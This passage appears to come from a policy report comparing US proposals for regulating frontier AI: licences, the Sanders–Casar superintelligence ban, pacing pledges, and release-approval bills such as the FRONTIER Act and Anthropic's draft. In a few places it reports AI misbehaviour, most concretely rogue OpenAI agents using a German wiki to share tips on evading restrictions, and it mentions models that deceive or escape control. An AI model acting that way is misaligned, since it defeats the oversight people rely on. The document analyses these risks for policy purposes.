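If a court did find speech at stake, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. American courts distrust prior restraints but do not always forbid them. They may uphold a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher argue that a scheme for approving models could meet all four conditions.

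The outcome may also depend on what the regulator tests. A rule against models that give instructions for making biological weapons targets particular content, so a court may require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few laws pass. Mark and Scher are encouraged by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. A court might similarly accept the future risk of an AI-assisted biological attack as a justification, although some judges could find loss of control over a model too abstract a risk.

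A licence to train may be easier to defend than a licence to release because it controls the use of chips, and Mark and Scher place hardware outside First Amendment protection. A developer could still publish and discuss its algorithms while waiting for permission to run them at scale.

The second objection is that no existing agency has clear authority to license frontier models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of great economic or political significance. In 2024 the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can only set voluntary standards, and the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports on training runs, exists to secure supplies for national defence.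 Mark and Scher reply that Congress should grant the power explicitly. That would answer most of the objection, but the licence would then depend on Congress, which has yet to pass any law on frontier models.

Even with that authority, an agency's tests could be out of date before they took effect. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more open to public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Approval to collect information from companies can take 208 days, which may be longer than the training run. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. They note that Congress's auditors found in a 2012 survey that federal agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But if officials could rewrite their standards quickly and with little outside scrutiny, developers could more easily argue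 that the standards were not clear enough for a licence that restricts speech.

A safety test is easier to defend in court than a test of net benefit. A judge can check whether a model exceeded a stated score on a hacking test, but it is much harder to check an official's view that a model would do society more harm than good. American courts are also suspicious of licensing laws that give officials so much discretion over speech. However, the rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* reserves the largest choices for elected politicians, which resembles the case for letting a minister decide whether a model is justified. Congress could decide by statute which kinds of model to allow, and leave an agency to decide which developers may train them.

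## Pauses and bans as decisions that no such model may be built

A licensing agency reviews developers one at a time and expects to approve some of them, whereas a government that imposes a pause or ban rejects a whole class of models at once, however careful a particular developer is. Pauses and bans are therefore the closest thing in AI policy to a justification decision that rejects a practice, as ICRP does with radioactive toys.

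Some proposals would ban a class of models permanently, and others only until a stated condition is met. The heads of several leading developers would instead let development continue more slowly, which they call pacing.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced his own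 AI company that July.

Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so the request is out of date. But the letter applied something close to the justification test. Its signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. A safe model that benefited nobody would fail that test, although it would pass most of the licensing designs. The signatories also insisted that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but they did not name anyone who would judge whether the effects would be positive.

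The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories also include people who seldom agree on politics, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

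The two conditions divide the judgement much as British nuclear law does. Scientists would assess the danger, and the public, instead of a minister, would decide whether to accept it. Neither condition requires proof that superintelligence would do more good than harm, though people who supported building it would presumably have weighed that for themselves. Even if both conditions were met, nobody would have to lift the prohibition, because the signatories ask only that it stay in place until then.

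Scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is controllable until someone has built it and tried to control it. Regulators in other industries rely on test flights and prototypes, but the prohibition would rule out building a prototype. Supporters can answer that they want the prohibition for this reason, since a prototype that escaped control might leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Whether scientists could ever agree under the prohibition therefore depends on how much they can learn from weaker models, and they disagree about that.

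In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A developer could still train a more capable model in its existing data centres, so the bill would limit the growth of computing power without ruling out any kind of model.

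### What the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain has the same aim.

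Sanders argues that if the heads of AI companies acknowledge they are losing control of the technology, society should not let them make it more powerful. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). However, OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

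The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and they cover different models.

The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The second definition is closer to the actual danger, and it could catch a specialised system that is poor at most things. But it would be hard to apply, because evaluators cannot test this ability directly and would have to infer it from how well the system hacks, plans and deceives in experiments.

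The first definition may cover systems that many people would call human-level. The outline of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced requires a system to exceed human performance, but only in "most domains or tasks", which is a weaker requirement than the Future of Life Institute's "essentially all". OpenAI uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify. A product that OpenAI describes as AGI could therefore come close to the bill's definition of superintelligence. Whether it met that definition would depend largely on whether it was compared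 with an average person or an expert.

The ban would also cover less capable systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

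Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the models that leading developers already have. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. The argument is hard to rebut, particularly since the ban covers possession and use inside the company. A developer might comply by removing the dangerous capabilities, because the outline has the new agency supervise their removal. But nobody can easily remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

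The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A company that planned to use 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to wait, however good its safeguards were. Since the pause has no end date, its length would depend on whoever ran the government. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted the models quickly could fill them with people who favoured lenient rules.

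After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. This is probably the federal permit that Wilkins described in November. The company would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release. The scheme would then become licensing, with officials deciding whether a given company could build safely. Congress would already have made the justification decision in the statute, by banning superintelligence and allowing other advanced models on conditions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that the technology might bring medical breakthroughs.

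Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. An engineer surprised by a new trait during training would probably not be reckless, but one who kept scaling up a model that had nearly shown the trait might be.

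Several employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that one of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The article also says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Casar hopes some Republicans would support it.

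A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, as it can any statute. The practical difference from a conditional pause is that supporters of superintelligence would have to win a vote to lift the ban, rather than meet a safety standard.

### Slowing down without refusing

Developers have mostly asked for something milder. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 28 July employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) lists among its signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.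 OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By 4 August it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main worry was that AI systems might start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to slow down later with a third party's support. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to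 less cautious rivals.

The tone changed in September, when Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei cited models' growing ability to build their successors and the summer's run of safety incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, one fear was that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

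Amodei's plan has three steps, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, sets out:

- every frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress
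- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, beginning with agreements that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic took the first step immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators similar access, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the essay made a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Slowing every developer would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage, but that does not show the proposal is wrong.

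Only the second step would slow development, and it is the vaguest. Developers could agree to limit how fast they increase training computation, for example, or how much of their research they hand over to models. Either limit would need a measure that rivals could check. Amodei believes that even a couple of years of pacing would give safety researchers time to reduce the risk. That would be true if they mainly lack time, but less so if they need more capable models to study.

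So far, progress in frontier AI shows little sign of slowing. In early November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

Pacing resembles optimisation more than justification, because its supporters assume that the models should exist and accept delay in order to reduce the risk while keeping the benefits. But the resemblance is only partial. A reactor operator can make its own plant safer whatever other operators do, whereas an AI developer that slows down while its rivals do not may delay the dangerous capability by only a few months.

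The dose limit is a closer comparison. It counts a person's exposure from every regulated source, so a regulator has to look across operators. A limit on the pace of progress would likewise have to apply to the frontier as a whole. But radiation regulators can base their limits on decades of health evidence, while nobody knows what rate of AI progress is safe. Pacing can also turn into a conditional pause. If the common standards barred developers from training the next generation of models until the current one had passed its tests, a developer whose model failed would be in much the same position as under the Sanders and Casar bill.

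The proposals also differ in who could lift or relax the restriction.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift or relax it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, used to agree on safety rules | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support, at a minimum | Not specified |
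| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Repeal | Congress |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A staffed department with clear rules | The new department |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Governments and developers, once the tools exist |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The rate of progress | Not specified | Companies in democratic countries, then governments |

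### If a rival state goes on building

The main objection to all these proposals is that other countries would carry on developing AI. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", adding that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei had made a similar argument in an earlier essay, calling the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

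One fear behind the objection is that a national ban would not prevent the harm, because someone else would build the dangerous model. The other is that a country that stopped would be powerless against one that continued. Both possibilities affect whether building a model is justified, because they change what a government should expect to happen if it refuses.

Suppose two countries can each build a dangerous model, and each model built adds five percentage points to the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. If one government expects the other to build, its own refusal would only reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, and would leave the other country alone with the economic and military gains. It might reasonably conclude that building is justified. If the other government reasons the same way, the world runs a 10% risk, even though both governments might have preferred that neither model existed.

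So the objection is a good argument against acting alone, but it does not show that developers should make the decision. A government knows more than a company about what a rival state is doing, and only governments can make treaties. And if the American lead is as large as Trump claims, the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind. A slowdown might even delay its rivals, to the extent that they learn from American models.

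Sanders replies by proposing a verified agreement. In the interview with Cappelletti, the senator noted that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. The treaty they signed in 1987 abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. Inspectors could similarly check large data centres for secret training runs, as Belfield suggests. But unlike missiles, the chips that can train a frontier model also have civilian uses, such as running a bank's software. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets.

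Export controls are a second reply, since they can slow a rival that has not agreed to anything, at least while it depends on foreign chips. Anthropic argues that tighter controls would preserve the American lead, and that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety while it is ahead. Sanders and Casar also list export controls, but as a way to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The two purposes may conflict, because China has less reason to accept limits if it thinks the controls are meant to help America win. Belfield's proposal would let China buy chips in return for accepting the same rules, which might make it more willing.

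The two governments have at least begun to talk. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, and he and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. It concerns how armies use finished systems, so a country could keep to it while training any model it liked.

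Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated in 2027 during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Most of the compact would concern how developers make models safe and what they report, but countries that had exchanged such information for some years might find it easier to verify a pause.

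### Why a national decision suits a reactor better

A country that refuses nuclear power gets most of what it wants from the refusal. Austrians voted in 1978 against starting up their only nuclear power station, and the country has generated no nuclear electricity since. It has no waste of its own from nuclear power to store, and the most likely accidents, which are small, cannot happen on its territory. The protection is incomplete, because Austria's neighbours run reactors and fallout from Chernobyl reached it in 1986. After that accident, governments agreed to warn each other of radioactive releases that might cross a border, but did not give each other a veto over new reactors.

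Refusing to let a frontier model be built gives a country only limited protection, because a model built elsewhere can be copied across borders and an agent can do damage anywhere that has an internet connection. Nolan recounts that rogue OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions. A German minister could have barred German companies from training such models, but could not have stopped OpenAI from training them.

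This also distorts the decision in the country where the developer is based. That country receives much of the profit, tax revenue and military advantage, while a large part of the risk falls on foreigners. A minister who weighs only national benefits and harms will therefore approve some models that would be refused if the effects on foreigners were counted too. Refusing a model means giving up the whole national benefit for a safety gain that mostly goes to other countries. A nuclear reactor's benefits and harms fall largely on the same population, so a national judgement comes reasonably close to the right one.

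Few countries can train frontier models, which makes the problem more manageable. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies concerned, and control over the chip supply could restrain many of the rest. But the case for letting a minister decide was that the minister answers to the people who bear the risk. If the two governments decided together which models may be built, most of those people would live in other countries and have no vote on either government.

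## The case for government approval of release but not of training

Under release approval, developers can train any model they like, but the government can stop a finished model from reaching the public. Several American proposals of 2026 take this middle position. Unlike a licence to train, release approval lets officials judge a model they can test instead of relying on a forecast of what it will be like. It does not protect against harm that a model does inside the company before release.

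### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026, Amodei argued for regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test and audit each model, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards.

Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would meanwhile supply the evidence for more precise laws. Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, chiefly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April. It found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser,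 according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as the essay.

Salvador also starts from the FAA but concludes that developers should need the government's consent before training, so the comparison does not settle when the state should step in. Anyone who draws it does, however, assume that the technology is justified. Amodei describes cars, aircraft and drugs as essential to the modern economy but able to kill many people if badly designed or operated. The FAA checks whether an aircraft is safe, and nobody expects it to decide whether the country should have aircraft at all.

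Amodei offers the comparison only for "the current stage of the exponential". He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten all of humanity, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. States control who may enrich uranium to weapons grade, rather than letting a company make it and then deciding whether the company may sell it. If models became that dangerous, approval at release would come too late. Three months after the essay, Amodei was already calling for an immediate slowdown.

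### How Anthropic's framework would stop a model

Anthropic (2026) turned the argument into a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse.

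Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and state in a published review whether it agrees with the developer's estimate of each risk. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government body could eventually take over the evaluations.

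A designated agency could then act on any of four violations. Three are procedural: a missing report or evaluation, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and an evaluation with too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation, that the models pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

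Anthropic also lists checks against abuse, which lawmakers could combine. They could require the agency to ask a court for every remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers, and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and give developers a quick route to appeal.

This is looser than aviation, because a developer could release a model without waiting for anyone's consent. If lawmakers adopted the check on the agency's own judgement, an official who thought a model dangerous could not stop it on that ground unless the developer or the evaluator had reported a significant risk. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also expected critics to accuse the company of seeking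 strict rules to lock in its dominance.

### Who could block a release, and who would have to prove the case

The proposal closest to aircraft certification is *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way. It calls for an independent review of every new frontier model, and no release for a model that fails. The reviewer could be a government-licensed private auditor or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. Since a developer could not release a model until it passed, the developer would in effect carry the burden of proof.

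Sexton would make refusals temporary and, where possible, reversible, and would let defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before everyone else. Sexton admits in the memo that agencies can take years over decisions that developers need in months, and that a White House could misuse the power. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year.

The main bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

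The Secretary could act before completing a full assessment, and without warning the developer if the danger left no time. This provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Except on constitutional claims, a court could review an order only once it was final, and could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

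The Secretary's power also covers development and internal use, so the bill goes further than release approval. It is weaker in another respect, because the Secretary may act but does not have to examine any particular model. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone, official or auditor, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

The bill also contains a provision much closer to ICRP's principle of justification than anything in the licensing designs. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether the developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But the auditor would be a private firm paid by the developer rather than a public authority,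 though it would use methods that an official had approved.

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. According to Newsquawk (2026), citing the congressional news outlet Punchbowl, they came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

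In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part. Developers would have to hand over the model, but it would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not stop a developer that cooperated and got a bad result.

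OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published eight days before Amodei's essay, has a similar gap. OpenAI would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models once the agency had enough expertise and staff. But CAISI's role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with their releases.

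OpenAI also writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. That is hard to reconcile with letting each lab release a model against the evaluator's advice. OpenAI's best defence is that CAISI is not ready for more responsibilities, and the blueprint does recommend adding them step by step.

| Proposal | Who could block a release | On what evidence | Who would have to prove the case |
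|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way, August 2026 | CAISI or a licensed auditor | A failed safety review | In effect, the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary at a hearing; the developer if it then goes to court |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Not published |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A listed violation, including a reported significant risk | The agency |
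| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Department of Energy | The developer's failure to take part in testing | No safety case to prove |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft, last edited on 29 September, would let a court halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The Commerce Department would have to petition for the order and make the case for it.

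To suspend a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to prove that the risk is foreseeable and imminent and exceeds a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order the suspension, and the draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

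Safety advocates complained in October that Anthropic's bill was too weak, although in June the company's critics had seemed likely to complain that it wanted rules too strict for its rivals. Hashim (2026) makes the fullest case that the bill is too weak, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Under the bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

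The evaluators are a second weakness. They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so that only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

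Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, that the damage thresholds came from California law and were probably due for another look, and that Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws. He defended a "meaningful standard" in court for blocking a model, because the power to do so is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

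Cimino compared the procedure with emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. A court can also issue a temporary order against an imminently dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer, which weakens the comparison as support for Anthropic.

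Anthropic had reason to fear abuse of government power. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, without going to court. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with its ban on any other agency suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban, which applies even to the president when the reason for suspension is an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Act lets the Secretary act quickly instead, which Anthropic's draft does not.

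Which design is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a wrongful provisional order would hold up a developer and its customers for up to 45 days. People could die because of a wrongful delay under Anthropic's draft, and nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. That favours letting officials act first, at least for short periods. Even with the time limit, though, an official could extract favours from a company merely by threatening an order.

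### A model with a 5% chance of enabling an attack

Suppose the company with the planned training run has now finished its model. Outside evaluators think there is a 5% chance that, even with its safeguards, the model will help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 2,000 people within a year of release. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but in 19 cases out of 20 no such attack happens.

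OpenAI's blueprint would not stop the model's release. CAISI would report the 5% and recommend better safeguards, but the company could still release the model if it published the finding and explained its decision. S. 2938 would not stop the release either, provided the company had cooperated with the tests.

Anthropic's draft bill probably would not stop it either. An attack of this size is far above the bill's threshold of 50 deaths, and biological weapons are on its list, but the department would have trouble showing that the danger is imminent. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack during the 45 days that an order would last is only about 0.6%. The company's lawyers would argue that this is not imminent, and that withholding a model that speeds up drug discovery would also do harm. The department would have a much better chance if it knew of a group that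 was already planning an attack.

Anthropic's own framework, written four months earlier, would be more likely to cover the model. It requires only a "significant" risk, not an imminent one, and a 5% risk would surely qualify. The agency could fine the company, block its next models or, if it considered the case extreme, restrict this one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor and the Secretary could reach opposite answers about the same model. The auditor has to compare the danger with the benefits, so a model that was likely to save several hundred lives through new drugs might pass. The Secretary does not have to consider the benefits. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and the Secretary could argue that a 5% risk is present from the day of release, even if the attack is months away. A judge might reply that this reading makes every catastrophic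 risk imminent, and the Secretary could lose, since the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to agencies on what a law means. By then, the provisional order would have kept the model off the market for several weeks.

Third Way's review would probably stop the model, because few reviewers would call a 5% chance of 2,000 deaths safe. The Senate negotiators' draft might also stop it, depending on what "unsafe" meant in the final text.

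None of the published proposals states what chance of catastrophe is too high. Under Third Way's plan, a reviewer would have to decide this for every model before release. A government that could act only against imminent risks might avoid the question for years. People who prepare a biological attack in secret give little warning, so officials might not be able to show the danger was imminent until the attackers had the help they needed.

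## The case for leaving the decision to developers

Opponents of government approval would let the company decide whether to train its model and whether to release it. Few oppose all rules. Most accept disclosure, outside testing and lawsuits, and object only to making the company get an official's permission.

Much of the argument for leaving the decision to developers dates from May 2026, when the White House was considering an executive order on frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the order might require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. Two Washington think tanks responded, the Center for Data Innovation with Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* and the American Enterprise Institute with Lyons's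 *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). The order that President Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

### What developers know about their models

A developer works every day with a model that officials mostly read about in documents. Lyons argues that companies have "superior knowledge of their own models" and that commercial interests and concern for their reputation lead them to police themselves when the stakes are high. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview. After its own tests, Anthropic decided, without being legally required to, to keep the model from the public and give it to a small group of firms, including Amazon and Google, to strengthen their defences.

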